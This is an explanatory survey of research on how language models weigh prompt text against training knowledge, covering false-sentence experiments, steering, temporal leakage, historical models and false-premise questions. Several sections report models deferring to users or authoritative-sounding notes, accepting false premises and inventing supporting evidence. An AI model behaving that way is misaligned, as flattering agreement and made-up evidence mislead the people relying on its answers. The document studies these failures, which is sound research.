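One sentence in a prompt can contradict the date that thousands of training documents give for the fall of the Berlin Wall. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict, and they create such conflicts to see whether the answer follows the prompt or the training data. A user can also try to exclude training data, for example by telling the model to use nothing it learned about the years after 2010. If this worked reliably, anyone could remove the influence of that data for the length of a conversation without retraining the model.

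### The standard experiment

Most studies follow the same steps, which Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) set out formally in *That's Deprecated!*. The researcher gives a model $M$ a question $q$ with nothing else in the prompt and records the answer, $y=M(q)$. This is the remembered answer, which need not be true. The researcher then writes a statement $c'$ that contradicts it and asks again:

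$$y'=M(c',q).$$

The new answer may repeat $y$, agree with $c'$ or do neither. In the Berlin Wall example, $q$ might be "In what year did the Berlin Wall fall?" and $c'$ might be "The Berlin Wall fell in 1987." Here the false year is in a separate sentence, and the question doesn't assume it.

Bae and colleagues tested this on three small Llama 3 models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights. The models mostly answered from memory about the capitals of countries and mostly followed the prompt about Olympic gold medallists, which they had presumably learned less well. In a second test, the models wrote short Python programs, and the researchers then stated in the prompt that a function the models had used was deprecated, meaning that programmers should stop using it. The models should follow the prompt in this case, because programming libraries change after training ends. All three still used the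 old function most of the time. Naming a replacement didn't solve the problem, and the largest model was the most likely to put both functions in its program.

### One false sentence against a remembered fact

Published results on knowledge conflicts look contradictory. Shayne Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that models kept the answer they had learned in training about 47 per cent of the time, while Jian Xie and colleagues found in 2024 that models followed the prompt about 96 per cent of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that such studies test different situations. In the first regime, the model sees only a passage and a question, and the result depends mostly on the quality of the passage. In the second, the model has already given its own answer, and the result depends on how well it knows the fact. In the third, the instructions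 specify which source the model should use.

The quality of the passages could explain the gap between the two older studies. Longpre's team swapped one name for another in real passages, so the rest of the text still fitted the original name, while Xie's team used fluent passages written for the purpose. But the studies also used models from different years, and Jeripity Venkata's experiment didn't vary passage quality.

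That experiment asked five models 450 questions, mostly about films, books and the people who made them. A false sentence might name the wrong director, for example. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the false sentence. Obscure facts are the bottom third by Wikipedia page views, and famous facts are the top third. The last column comes from a smaller test with 100 of the questions.

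| Model | Sentence comes before the question | Model has already answered, obscure facts | Model has already answered, famous facts | Model must use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |

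Without further instructions, the model usually followed one unsupported sentence over what it had learned in training. For famous facts, it resisted the false sentence more often once it had already given an answer. But that answer was then in the prompt too, as the model's own turn, so the test no longer compared the prompt with the weights alone. Having the answer in the prompt was not enough by itself to produce this resistance, because when a single message included a report of what GPT-5.5 had said earlier and then the false sentence, the model followed the false sentence 98.2 per cent of the time. The two-turn version also included a statement that a new source disagreed, and this wording may account for some of the extra resistance.

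Instructions had the largest effect. All five models followed the false sentence every time if they were told to answer only from the document. When they were told instead that the document might contain errors and that they should use their own knowledge, Claude, GPT and Gemini nearly always went back to the answer they had learned in training, but DeepSeek and Llama often did not. A prompt can therefore make a model disregard a sentence that is still in its context.

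Prompt text can also interfere with recall when it doesn't contradict the training data. Jeripity Venkata cites a 2024 study by Cheng and colleagues, in which adding text to the prompt, even irrelevant text, often made six models fail questions they could otherwise answer. A model might name the director of *The Dark Knight* correctly, then fail after a passage about medieval poetry. The models failed in this way in more than 60 per cent of cases. They are now old, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that training data and prompt form one body of text, because a passage about poetry gives no reason to doubt what the rest of the text says about films.

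### Size, fame and phrasing

In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) investigated what determines whether a model answers from the prompt or from what it learned in training. They tested 31 models with prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:", and also asked about athletes, authors, companies and official languages.

Larger models more often answered from memory when the prompt contradicted it, partly because they had learned more facts. Small models rarely overrode a false claim about who wrote a book, but several of them couldn't name the author without the claim either. In 17 of the 31 models, answers from memory were also clearly more common for countries that people write about a lot. This effect disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that models trained on so much text may have learned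 a lot even about rarely mentioned countries, or that the researchers' word counts may not match Qwen's training data.

Post-training had no consistent effect. It lowered the share of remembered answers by 13 percentage points on average in Qwen3 but raised it by 21 in the instruction-following versions of Ministral-3. The wording of the question mattered more than any of this. Replacing the question with the unfinished sentence "Of course, the capital of Poland is" changed the share of remembered answers by up to 95 points for the same model and false statement.

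Fouilhé and colleagues also inserted about 128 tokens of text about plant cells between the false statement and the question. In Pythia-2.8B, an older base model, this raised the share of answers that followed the prompt from 29 to 93 per cent. In other model families, the same passage often lowered that share, by up to 39 points. A fluent passage elaborating the false claim was the only addition that shifted the share in the same direction in all 31 models, with a median effect of 19 points. How strongly a statement in the prompt competes with a fact learned in training therefore depends on the model and the surrounding text.

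### Facts that change and facts that don't

*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) reports that false passages persuaded models more easily about facts that never change than about facts that do. One would hope for the opposite, that a prompt could easily update a model on who is prime minister but not on when the Berlin Wall fell. Augenstein's group tested this with DynamicQA, a dataset they built of facts that never change, facts that change over time and facts that people dispute. A fact's changeability was a better predictor of the outcome than its fame.

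Part of this may come from the group measuring persuasion by how far a passage shifted the model's probabilities. Suppose a passage raises the probability of the answer it supports to 0.95. If the model previously gave that answer 0.01, the shift is 0.94. If the model had learned several prime ministers and already gave this one 0.30, the shift is only 0.65, although the final probability is the same.

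Jeripity Venkata tested a related idea by counting how often editors had revised each subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts. The count predicted nothing once fame was taken into account. The two results are compatible, because a finished work's director or author doesn't change, and most edits to a film's entry don't concern its director.

All these experiments may also make conflicts seem more important than they usually are. Augenstein's group collected real web pages for checking claims and found that such conflicts were rare. The pages that influenced models most were assertive, to the point and worded similarly to the question.

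### What happens inside the model

Each layer of a model has many sets of attention matrices, called heads. Take the prompt "The capital of France is Lyon. What is the capital of France?" At the last position, one head may attend to "Lyon" and pass on its vector, making that answer more likely. Another may attend to "France", whose vector includes facts that lower layers have retrieved, such as that its capital is Paris. In 2024, Zhuoran Jin and colleagues called these context heads and memory heads, and found that switching some of them off could change a model's answers.

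According to Fouilhé and colleagues, Gaotang Li and colleagues found in 2025 that a slight change in the conflict can make heads swap roles, so the labels are not fixed. This can happen because a head's queries and keys depend on the prompt as well as on its trained matrices. A head that matches likely answers near the word "capital" will attend to "Lyon" in one prompt, but in another its best match may be the vector for "France". Switching off the head would then remove the prompt's answer in the first case and the answer learned in training in the second.

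The choice between the two answers becomes visible late in the computation. Fouilhé and colleagues converted each layer's vectors into token probabilities and found that the two answers separated decisively only in the second half of the network. Bae and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell from the internal vectors which source an answer relied on, and it was most accurate in the later layers. When they tested a classifier trained on questions about capitals and medals on programming tasks, it did little better than guessing in most layers, but its accuracy reached 81 per cent in some layers of the largest model.

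In October 2026, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, reported that a single direction in a model's internal vectors could shift its answers either way. They collected questions that a model answered correctly alone and wrongly after a false sentence. At the last token of each prompt, they recorded the model's vector and averaged the results separately for prompts without the sentence ($\bar h_{\text{alone}}$) and with it ($\bar h_{\text{conflict}}$). They used the layer where the two averages pointed in the most different directions. The steering direction is the difference between them, and the researchers add a multiple of it to the vector $h$ while the model is answering:

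$$v=\bar h_{\text{alone}}-\bar h_{\text{conflict}},\qquad h'=h+\alpha v.$$

If the averages are $(3,1)$ and $(1,2)$, then $v=(2,-1)$. Adding all of $v$ to a conflict vector of $(1,2)$ gives $(3,1)$, as though the sentence about Lyon were absent. Adding half of $v$ gives $(2,1.5)$. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the model further towards Lyon.

On real questions with altered passages, steering towards the remembered answer raised its share from 33 to 81 per cent for Gemma 2 9B, but only from 47 to 55 per cent for Qwen3-8B. Steering towards the prompt raised Qwen's share of answers from the prompt from 37 to 56 per cent. For Llama 3.1 8B, the direction learned on one dataset raised remembered answers from 16 to 84 per cent on a second dataset, but only from 36 to 39 per cent on a third. Steering towards the prompt also raised Llama's score from 62 to 82 per cent on a test with deliberately false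 retrieved documents.

Lou and colleagues call the direction a control axis rather than a complete mechanism, and their other tests support this caution. They built a second direction from prompts with irrelevant text in place of the false sentence. On one dataset, it raised the share of remembered answers from 16 to 74 per cent, while the original direction raised it to 87 per cent. Much of the effect may therefore depend on whether any text precedes the question, which would fit the finding that a passage about poetry can suppress a known answer. Even when there was no conflict, steering towards memory reduced accuracy to between 81 and 98 per cent, depending on the dataset, on questions that the model had always answered correctly without a passage.

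### Telling a model to ignore the future

A model that can ignore a document when told to might also be able to ignore part of its training. This would help economists test whether a language model can forecast growth. They would like to ask it about 2015 as if it knew only what people knew then. If it remembers the outcome, the test can't show whether it can forecast, a problem known as look-ahead bias.

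Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, asked GPT-4o for the American growth rate in each quarter since 1990 and told it to use no information from after 2010. When this instruction appeared only in the system message, the model refused to answer for one of the 51 quarters after 2010. For the other 50, its average error was 0.05 percentage points, and it was right 98 per cent of the time about whether growth exceeded 2.5 per cent. It was slightly less accurate for quarters up to 2010. For quarters after its training data ended in October 2023, it was right only 40 per cent of the time.

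Repeating the instruction in the user's message made a large difference. The model then refused 38 of the 51 quarters, got 9 of the other 13 right and had an average error of 0.59 points. This looks like partial success, but Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that nobody can confirm it from the answers. Write $D_{\le 2010}$ for the training data up to the end of 2010. The economist wants

$$P_{\theta(D_{\le 2010})}(y\mid x),$$

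the answer of a model trained only on that data, but can observe only

$$P_{\theta(D)}(y\mid x,\ \text{“use nothing after 2010”}).$$

A poor forecast could come from a model that can't use the later data, or from one that recalls the outcome but imitates someone who doesn't know it, while a good forecast could come from skill or recall. Outsiders who see only a model's answers face the same ambiguity when a developer has fine-tuned it to forget something. A test that fails to bring out a memory doesn't show that the memory is gone. The proof doesn't rule out forgetting, though, and someone with access to the weights might find better evidence.

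Knowledge of later events can also affect answers that involve no forecast. Lopez-Lira and colleagues give the example of a 2007 newspaper article on housing. A model trained only on text up to that year might classify it as optimistic, while one also trained on accounts of the 2008 crash might classify it as negative, even if its answer doesn't mention the crash.

Another approach is to hide the date from the model. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed names, numbers, places and dates from the opening statements of company earnings calls. GPT-4o still recognised one as the furniture maker Ethan Allen's call for the first quarter of 2018. It identified Apple in all 74 of its calls, and the exact quarter in 93 per cent of them. It named the firm in 31 per cent of small companies' calls. From single headlines with the names removed, it recognised the largest firms only 7.5 per cent of the time,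 which is still about five times the rate of random guessing.

### Training a model to notice leaks

Newer models also leak later knowledge. In an example from *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026), models asked to describe Twitter as of May 2015 may mention that Elon Musk bought the company in 2022 and renamed it X. The instruction "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" produced fewer leaks than "Assume today is May 1, 2009", and both worked better before the question than after it.

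Ding and colleagues then asked models about events as if it were 1, 14 or 30 days beforehand. On average, GPT-5.4 gave the actual outcome in 22 per cent of cases, Claude Opus 4.6 in 21 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 42 per cent. For GPT-5.4, the rate fell from 50 per cent at one day to 7 per cent at 30 days. They take this to mean that models are bad at judging dates close to the limit. But they count every correct answer as a leak, and some events are easy to predict a day ahead, so the figures probably include some genuine forecasts.

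Their remedy is to train a model as a critic. A stronger model receives a question, a date limit and a proposed answer, explains which claims come from after the limit, and gives a verdict. A smaller model then trains on these critiques. For Qwen2.5-7B, this reduced leaks on questions about events from 77 to 0.8 per cent, while ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers reduced them only to 36 per cent. A forecaster using only information from before the limit would sometimes be right, so a rate this close to zero suggests that the model often gives no definite answer. In longer, encyclopedia-style answers, 14 per cent of the model's claims still came from after the limit, down from 22 per cent.

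This method works only because the model retains the later knowledge. To reject a sentence about Musk in an answer for 2015, it must use the fact that he bought Twitter in 2022. When Ding and colleagues replaced the critiques about dates with critiques about general accuracy, the long answers leaked as much later knowledge as before training.

### Writing as if it were 1914

Facts with dates are the easiest leaks to detect, but training on modern text also affects style and attitudes. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) tested this in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* by giving GPT-4o passages from books published from 1905 to 1914 and asking it to continue them in the same style. A program trained to date prose placed most of the genuine passages in the early twentieth century and most of GPT-4o's continuations in the twenty-first. Giving GPT-4o 20 examples of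 period prose instead of one didn't help.

Fine-tuning a smaller version of the model on about 2,000 passages was enough to fool the dating program, but people were harder to fool. For a second test, the researchers chose subjects that people understood differently at the time, such as Alsace, then part of Germany, and the disease beriberi, which many writers blamed on a fungus. Expert readers tried to pick the genuine passage from four answers to each question. They chose the real passage 56 per cent of the time, the answer from the model fine-tuned for this test 30 per cent of the time, and an answer from one of the two ordinary models 14 per cent of the time. Some models broke the pretence completely in as many as a fifth of their answers, with remarks such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that".

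Prompting works much better now. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) asked models 866 questions based on texts from 1831 to 1930, each specifying a setting, such as an American encyclopedia of 1897. For tasks that required writing a passage to fit the setting, scores were scaled so that genuine passages averaged 90 points. GPT-4o scored 26, GPT-5.6 scored 72 and GPT-6 Astra scored 71. The dating program usually placed GPT-6 Astra's prose within about four years of the target date.

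The remaining faults are mostly exaggerations. Characters say "thee" and "thou" in novels where they wouldn't, and women become implausibly pious. A writer who exaggerates the differences between 1884 and the present is using knowledge of the present. *Chronologic* suggests that reflecting more on these differences may improve the imitations, since reasoning models could usually recognise their own weak answers when shown them beside genuine ones. On that view, later training data helps a model imitate the past, and a good imitation is not evidence that the model has set that data aside.

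### Models that have never seen later text

The only sure way to keep later text from influencing a model is to train one without it. Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) did this in *TimeCapsule*, training a model with 1.2 billion weights on 136,302 documents from 1800 to 1875. Most of the documents are British, and they include parliamentary records, periodicals and novels. The researchers write that the model "cannot know" about the airplane, rather than pretending not to.

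The researchers gave the model words that meant nothing, or something else, to Victorian writers. It described an airplane as "the only one which has been constructed in England" and quite useless, and the internet as the sea. For "computer", it wrote about an enlarged and diseased lung. Grigorian and Yaghoobian interpret this as a chain of associations from computing to mortality statistics to lungs, and suggest that a Victorian might have made sense of an unfamiliar idea in the same way. That is possible, but medical texts are the third-largest category in the training collection, and a small model can drift into medical language without any such chain. Testing invented words as well would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

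Excluding later text from training also makes the model less capable. On Victorian prose that wasn't in its training data, the model had a perplexity of 37.6, which is better than the 68.8 of GPT-2, an early model trained on web pages, but worse than the 16.5 of Mistral-7B, a larger modern model. The three models use different tokens, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but Mistral seems to predict Victorian prose better than a model trained on nothing else.

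*Chronologic* includes a fairer comparison between two models from the same family, each with 13 billion weights. Talkie-1930 was trained on text from before 1931, and the other model was trained on the web. The researchers measured which of several passages each model gave the highest probability. On fill-in questions, Talkie-1930 gave it to the genuine text 40 per cent of the time, and the web model did so 18 per cent of the time. But when models had to write their own answers to the fill-in questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 93 and the better version of Talkie-1930 scored 6. A modern model can reason its way to one suitable answer, while a period model's probabilities are closer to those of the period throughout. The commercial models were not in the first test because their makers don't publish the weights.

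Text from after a model's cutoff date can still enter it during post-training. A model of 1913 has no examples of a person chatting with an assistant, so someone has to write them, and modern examples contain modern words and ideas. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe a model with 7.2 billion weights, trained on 54 billion tokens. They restricted its training answers to vocabulary from the historical documents.

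For many languages and periods, there isn't enough text to train a useful model on that period alone. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained only on Polish from before 1918, which have "no posterior knowledge to suppress". An existing, carefully annotated collection of Polish from 1830 to 1918 has about a million words, which by a common rule of thumb is enough for a model with a hundred thousand weights. The researchers had to assemble 3.1 billion words to train a useful model.

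This kind of removal is also coarse. To find out what a model would have said without the text of 1876 to 1913, a researcher has to train two models from scratch. GPT-1914, a small model that Underwood and colleagues used in 2025, would have cost about $1,440 to train on rented processors. Even at that size, repeating this for every cut-off date and topic would soon be impractical. Only the developer of a leading commercial model could retrain it this way, so its users can only tell it to disregard its training data.

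## Questions that contain a false premise, such as a wrong date

A user who asks "Why did the Berlin Wall fall in 1987?" is asking for a reason and taking the year for granted, so the model has to depart from the question to object. If the user had instead written "The Berlin Wall fell in 1987," the model could dispute the claim directly. How the model responds to the question depends on both its training and conventions of conversation, which philosophers described long before chatbots existed.

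### Presupposition, common ground and accommodation

A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted. The negated sentence usually takes it for granted too. For example, "Anna knows that the Wall fell in 1987" and "Anna doesn't know that the Wall fell in 1987" both presuppose the date. Words such as "know", "discover", "regret", "the" and "why" introduce presuppositions. The user's question presupposes that there was a Berlin Wall, that it fell, and that it fell in 1987. Only the last is false, so the question still has a useful answer.

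In the 1970s the philosopher Robert Stalnaker explained presupposition in terms of common ground, which is what each person in a conversation accepts and supposes the others accept too. Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, give the example of Peter, who believes that France has a king and asks Mary how old he is. Mary knows there is no king. If she answers "65", Peter will conclude that she believes in the king too. If she answers "Wait a minute, there is no king of France", they can sort out the disagreement, though Peter will be somewhat embarrassed.

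Listeners often accept a new presupposition without objecting. If someone says "I have to pick up my sister at the airport" to a person who has never heard of the sister, the listener carries on as though they already knew about her. David Lewis named this "accommodation" in 1979. It saves a lot of time, and it is usually safe because people know whether they have a sister. It is less safe with the date of the Wall, because the user has no special authority on the subject and the model may have more accurate information.

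"Context" can also mean common ground, which matches neither the narrow sense of the word nor the wide one. The correct year, 1989, is in the training data and so in the wide context, but it isn't common ground, because the user evidently believes something else. The user's wrong year, 1987, is in the prompt, and it becomes common ground if the answer doesn't correct it. A correction brings 1989 from the weights into the context window, where the user can accept or dispute it.

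### Five possible replies

| Reply | When it is right |
|---|---|
| Explain why the Wall fell and mention no year | Rarely. The year must be unimportant, and a correction must get in the way of something the user needs |
| Explain why the Wall fell "in 1987" | Never, if the user wants to know what happened |
| State that the Wall fell in November 1989, then explain why | Nearly always |
| Ask what the user means | When the error could be somewhere else in the question, and the answer would then be very different |
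| Explain the fall in 1987 as part of a story | When the prompt is about a novel, a game or an alternative history |

A reply that mentions no year can mislead even if every sentence in it is true, because the user, like Peter, may take the lack of an objection as agreement. People sometimes avoid the awkwardness of correcting someone by using the right date in passing ("By November 1989, when the border opened, ..."). This is polite, but a user reading quickly may miss it.

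Asking the user for clarification makes more sense for a question like "Why did the Berlin Wall fall in 1961?" East Germany built the Wall that year, so the user may have meant to ask why it was built. If the year in the question is 1987, the mistake is more likely to be the year itself. The model can correct it to 1989, mention that Reagan gave his speech at the Wall in 1987 in case that caused the mix-up, and then explain why the Wall fell.

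Stalnaker's account also covers fiction, because people can accept something for the sake of a conversation without believing it. A novelist who has moved the fall of the Wall to 1987 wants the model to accept that date in the same way. Opening the prompt with "In the novel," makes it much more probable that the date is fictional, as in the calculation that treated the wrong year as evidence about who was writing.

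### How models handle dates

A model needs the right date to correct a wrong one, and early chatbots were weak on dates. *Temporal Blind Spots in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that Alpaca-7B and text-davinci-003 did much worse on questions with "when" or "how" than on those with "who", "what" or "where".

Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025), in *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, tested six somewhat later models, now also outdated, on the dates of major events since 1750. GPT-4 gave the right year for 77 per cent of the events and the right day for 56 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B gave the right year for 53 per cent and the right day for 13 per cent. It tended to give years that were too recent, and one answer was wrong by more than 300 years. The models could not always compare years that they could give correctly. When asked which of two events came first, GPT-4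 was right 70 per cent of the time for events ten years apart and 87 per cent for events a century apart.

Some models made little use of the year in a question. Wallat and colleagues found that Mistral-7B correctly names Nawaz Sharif as prime minister of Pakistan in 1992, but gives the same name for 1995, 2010 and 1970. The 1970 question has a false premise, because Pakistan had no prime minister that year, and the model answered it anyway. The researchers also deleted the year from 3,000 questions based on newspaper archives, and more than half of the previously correct answers stayed correct. A model can therefore do well on many dated questions while ignoring the date. If asked why the Berlin Wall fell in 1987, such a model would explain the fall without correcting the year.

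One of their tests moved the year in each question by one, five or ten years and checked whether the model still gave the original answer. GPT-4's score dropped from 43 per cent to 13, 17 and 13 per cent respectively. It is hard to say whether this is bad. If the question is who held an office, a different year should produce a different answer. If it is about an event that happened only once, a helpful model should recognise the event, correct the year and answer anyway. The test doesn't separate these cases and gives no credit for pointing out the error. The table also looks doubtful, because five of the six models have exactly the same score for a one-year shift as for a ten-year shift, and the sixth differs by 0.1.

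A model can also introduce a wrong date itself. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) includes a response that gives the correct status of a UNESCO heritage item but the wrong date, December 2011. A test that checks only the main answer would count this response as correct.

Leaving out the year produces odder mistakes. The informal post *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?* reports that GPT-4.1 answered "Yes" to its title question, which most people would take to mean last December. Asked whether Nazis ruled Germany on 7 December, the model answered "yes" with certainty, but for 12 December it gave "yes" a probability of only 20 per cent. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941, so the day alone seems to have suggested the year. One reader proposed that the model was treating the questions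 as history exam questions. That fits the view of the prompt as evidence about its source, although the instruction to answer in one word left the model little room to ask which year the user meant. In the same informal tests, GPT-4o seemed to give such answers less often than GPT-4.1. GPT-5 was even less likely than GPT-4.1 to answer as a person would, although it more often replied "Unclear" or "Year?".

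Models do much better when told to look for errors. In *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025), GPT-4.1 judged whether statements pairing a president with an event were chronologically possible. It did consistently well, whether a prompt contained 6 statements or 20. Its mistakes were mostly near the boundary between possible and impossible. It rejected some early uses of a technology that were possible, and accepted some impossible ones that involved recent technology.

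The benchmark *Time Present and Time Past* (August 2026) grades several of these outcomes separately. In one task, the model receives a document with a deliberately wrong value, and the grader records whether the answer adopts that value or mixes it with the true one. In another, the model has to explain where a statement is wrong, and it gets no credit for naming the wrong element. This is a better way to grade a reply about the Wall than checking whether it contains "1989", because "The Wall fell in 1987, and Germany reunified after the events of 1989" would pass that check. The explanation task is still easier than real use, because the model is told that there is an error, and a user with a wrong date gives no such warning.

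### False claims in five strengths

The most thorough recent test covers false premises of every sort. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, collected about 13,000 claims. Some 10,400 came from a game in which people write deceptive statements based on Wikipedia, 1,945 were about health and 693 were from scientific papers. The researchers turned every claim into queries of five strengths. For the Wall, the five would look roughly like this:

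| Strength | Query |
|---|---|
| Neutral | Did the Berlin Wall fall in 1987? |
| Mild | I think the Berlin Wall fell in 1987. Is that right? |
| Unequivocal | What evidence shows that the Berlin Wall fell in 1987? |
| Writing request | Write an article about how the Berlin Wall fell in 1987. |
| Writing demand | Write an article proving that the Berlin Wall fell in 1987, and cite authoritative sources. |

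A second model then classified each answer as agreeing with the claim, disagreeing with it or neutral. The researchers ran six models both with reasoning and with it switched off or set to a minimum. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, but the reasoning models still failed to challenge 26 to 42 per cent of the false claims. That range rose to 37 to 70 per cent at the strongest wording.

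The lower range is an average over all five strengths, including neutral questions that presuppose nothing, so it understates the problem for questions that do contain a presupposition. However, an answer that stayed neutral on a false claim counted as a failure, though it does less harm than agreement. The writing tasks are also ambiguous, because a model that writes a one-sided article on request may be following instructions. But few readers could tell such an article from a sincere one, especially if it has invented citations.

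Reasoning also changed the kinds of mistakes the models made. Qwen 3 8B challenged 55 per cent of false claims without reasoning and 67 per cent with it, but its accuracy on true claims fell from 77 to 70 per cent. Part of its improvement came from disagreeing more often overall. GPT-OSS 20B improved on both true and false claims, but its accuracy on partly true claims fell from 26 to 8 per cent because reasoning pushed it to take a side.

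### Nonsense questions

BullshitBench v2, by Peter Gostev, gives a far more favourable picture of the best models. Its 100 questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics use real terms in meaningless combinations, such as the "fiduciary intensity" of a board resolution. Three AI judges mark each answer green if the model clearly objects, amber if it notes a problem but answers anyway, and red if it treats the question as valid. By October 2026 the best models clearly objected to about 95 per cent of the questions.

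That figure is among the highest in a ranking where scores vary widely. In an earlier round, Arena, a company that compares AI models, reported scores from 2 to 91 per cent. Claude models took the first eleven places, while the best results from OpenAI and Google were both 48 per cent. Sathyanathan and colleagues tested widely used models available in December 2025, including some small ones but no Claude models, and reported the whole range of results instead of the best one.

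The two tests also differ in subject matter. A model can reject a question about fiduciary intensity without any particular fact, by detecting that the words don't fit together. To reject 1987 as the year the Berlin Wall fell, it needs the correct date, 1989, because the question makes sense with either year. Nonsense doesn't seem to be easier to reject, judging by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the only model that appears in both sets of results. With reasoning, it challenged 74 per cent of the false claims but clearly objected to only 20 per cent of the nonsense. The gap between the two tests therefore has more to do with which models took them than with the difficulty of the questions. A score of 95 per cent on nonsense doesn't show that the same model would catch 95 per cent of wrong dates.

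Arena found that several model families objected less often to these questions when they reasoned longer. It suggests that reasoning training teaches models to solve whatever problem they receive, so they use the extra reasoning to construct an answer. By contrast, reasoning helped with false claims, which may be because a false claim gives the model something to look up in memory.

Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a critique of the benchmark, offers another explanation. The judges are told to give zero to an answer that recognises the nonsense as a metaphor and then goes along with it. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, wrote that "fiduciary intensity" is not a standard legal term, proposed a definition and built a scoring scheme around it. All three judges gave it zero. The judges are also told to consider whether the answer outweighs the objection, which puts long answers at a disadvantage.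 Reasoning made Claude models' answers slightly shorter and other models' answers longer, so the benchmark may partly measure style.

This effect seems modest, judging by the critique's own figures. Only 6 per cent of the red answers contained a clear statement that something was wrong. Counting those as amber would raise DeepSeek's average from 0.43 to 0.48 out of 2 and Anthropic's from 1.35 to 1.36, which would hardly change the ranking. Changes in length accounted for about a seventh of the variation in how reasoning affected scores. The judges are a more serious worry, because they disagreed to some extent on 30 per cent of the answers, and the OpenAI judge scored OpenAI's models 0.26 points higher than the other two did.

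There is also a good argument for scoring what reaches the user. If a reply flags a medical term as invented but still gives a dosing schedule for it, the user may come to the same harm as if the reply had flagged nothing. But a scale that can deduct points for objecting and then answering is less suited to wrong dates. When a question gives the wrong year for the fall of the Berlin Wall, the best reply corrects the year and then explains the fall at length.

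### Three reasons for accepting a wrong date

A model might accept 1987 because it doesn't know the right year, because it knows but doesn't compare, or because it gives way to the user. These call for different remedies, and four questions, each in a new conversation, would help to tell them apart:

1. When did the Berlin Wall fall?
2. Did the Berlin Wall fall in 1987?
3. Why did the Berlin Wall fall in 1987?
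4. I teach history, and I'm certain that the Wall fell in 1987. Why did it?

A model that gets question 1 wrong lacks the fact. A model that answers 1989 there but accepts 1987 in question 3 has the fact but fails to apply it. If a model objects in question 3 but not in question 4, the teacher's confidence caused the change. Question 2 identifies models that tend to agree with whatever a question suggests.

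Lachenmaier and colleagues ran much of this test on German politics, using the positions that four parties declared before the 2024 European election. They first checked what the models knew by asking six times whether a party held a certain position, reversing the wording half the time. They then asked loaded questions, such as whether voters had discovered that the Christian Democrats wanted to replace the euro with a national currency. "Discovered" presupposes that the party wanted this, which it did not.

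GPT-4o accepted the false presupposition in 41 per cent of its answers and rejected it in 38 per cent, and the rest were too vague to classify. Lack of knowledge partly explains the acceptances. When the model had got at most one of the six direct questions right, it accepted the falsehood in all three attempts 85 per cent of the time. Even when it had got all six right, it rejected the falsehood in all three attempts only 53 per cent of the time, so it evidently often had the fact but did not use it to reject the falsehood. Two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B, rejected only 10 and 21 per cent of the false presuppositions, and knowledge made less difference to their answers.

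Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B had supported a false claim, along with the reasoning that preceded them. In 57 per cent of cases, the model expressed some doubt in its reasoning. In most of those, it then made a small factual error while collecting support for the claim, and built on that error until it reached a confident conclusion. In 43 per cent of all 240 cases, the model selected supporting points, left out contrary ones or misstated facts. About 12 per cent contained invented evidence, almost always in the writing tasks. A wrong historical detail seldom leads to a contradiction a few lines later, as a slip in mathematics often does, so nothing prompts the model to go back.

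The same study has good evidence of deference. Models agree more as the wording gets stronger, and ignorance of the fact can't explain this because each claim stays the same across the five strengths. Stronger wording also increases agreement with true claims, which suggests that the wording itself pushes models towards agreement. Lachenmaier and colleagues found a related pattern with direct questions, which GPT-4o answered correctly 90 per cent of the time when the correct answer was yes and 64 per cent when it was no. They compare this to face-saving, in which people avoid contradicting someone to protect that person's self-image. The comparison fits the behaviour well, but the model may simply have learned that agreement is a common continuation, or that human raters liked it.

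Deference to users is separate from deference to documents. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, gave eight models trivia questions with a note endorsing a wrong answer. In one version the note cited "the verified source", and in another the user claimed to be a domain expert who was "pretty sure". The verified source overturned 45 to 88 per cent of previously correct answers in seven of the eight models, and in most of them it had more influence than the user did. Neither version swayed Gemini 3.1 Pro. The notes stated the wrong answer openly instead of presupposing it, but the results still imply that a model which has learned to correct a wrong year in a user's question could accept the same year from a web page it finds while searching.

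### What happens inside the model

*Whispers that Shake Foundations* (2024) looked for the source of such errors in the model's attention heads. The researchers measured how much each head influenced the answers to questions with false premises, kept the heads whose influence exceeded a threshold, and ranked them by how often they appeared. These heads attended to the words around the current token and did not use the connection between the subject of the question and the false detail. In the question about the Wall, such a head would pass on information about 1987 without relating it to the Wall. The researchers' remedy, FAITH, restrains these heads.

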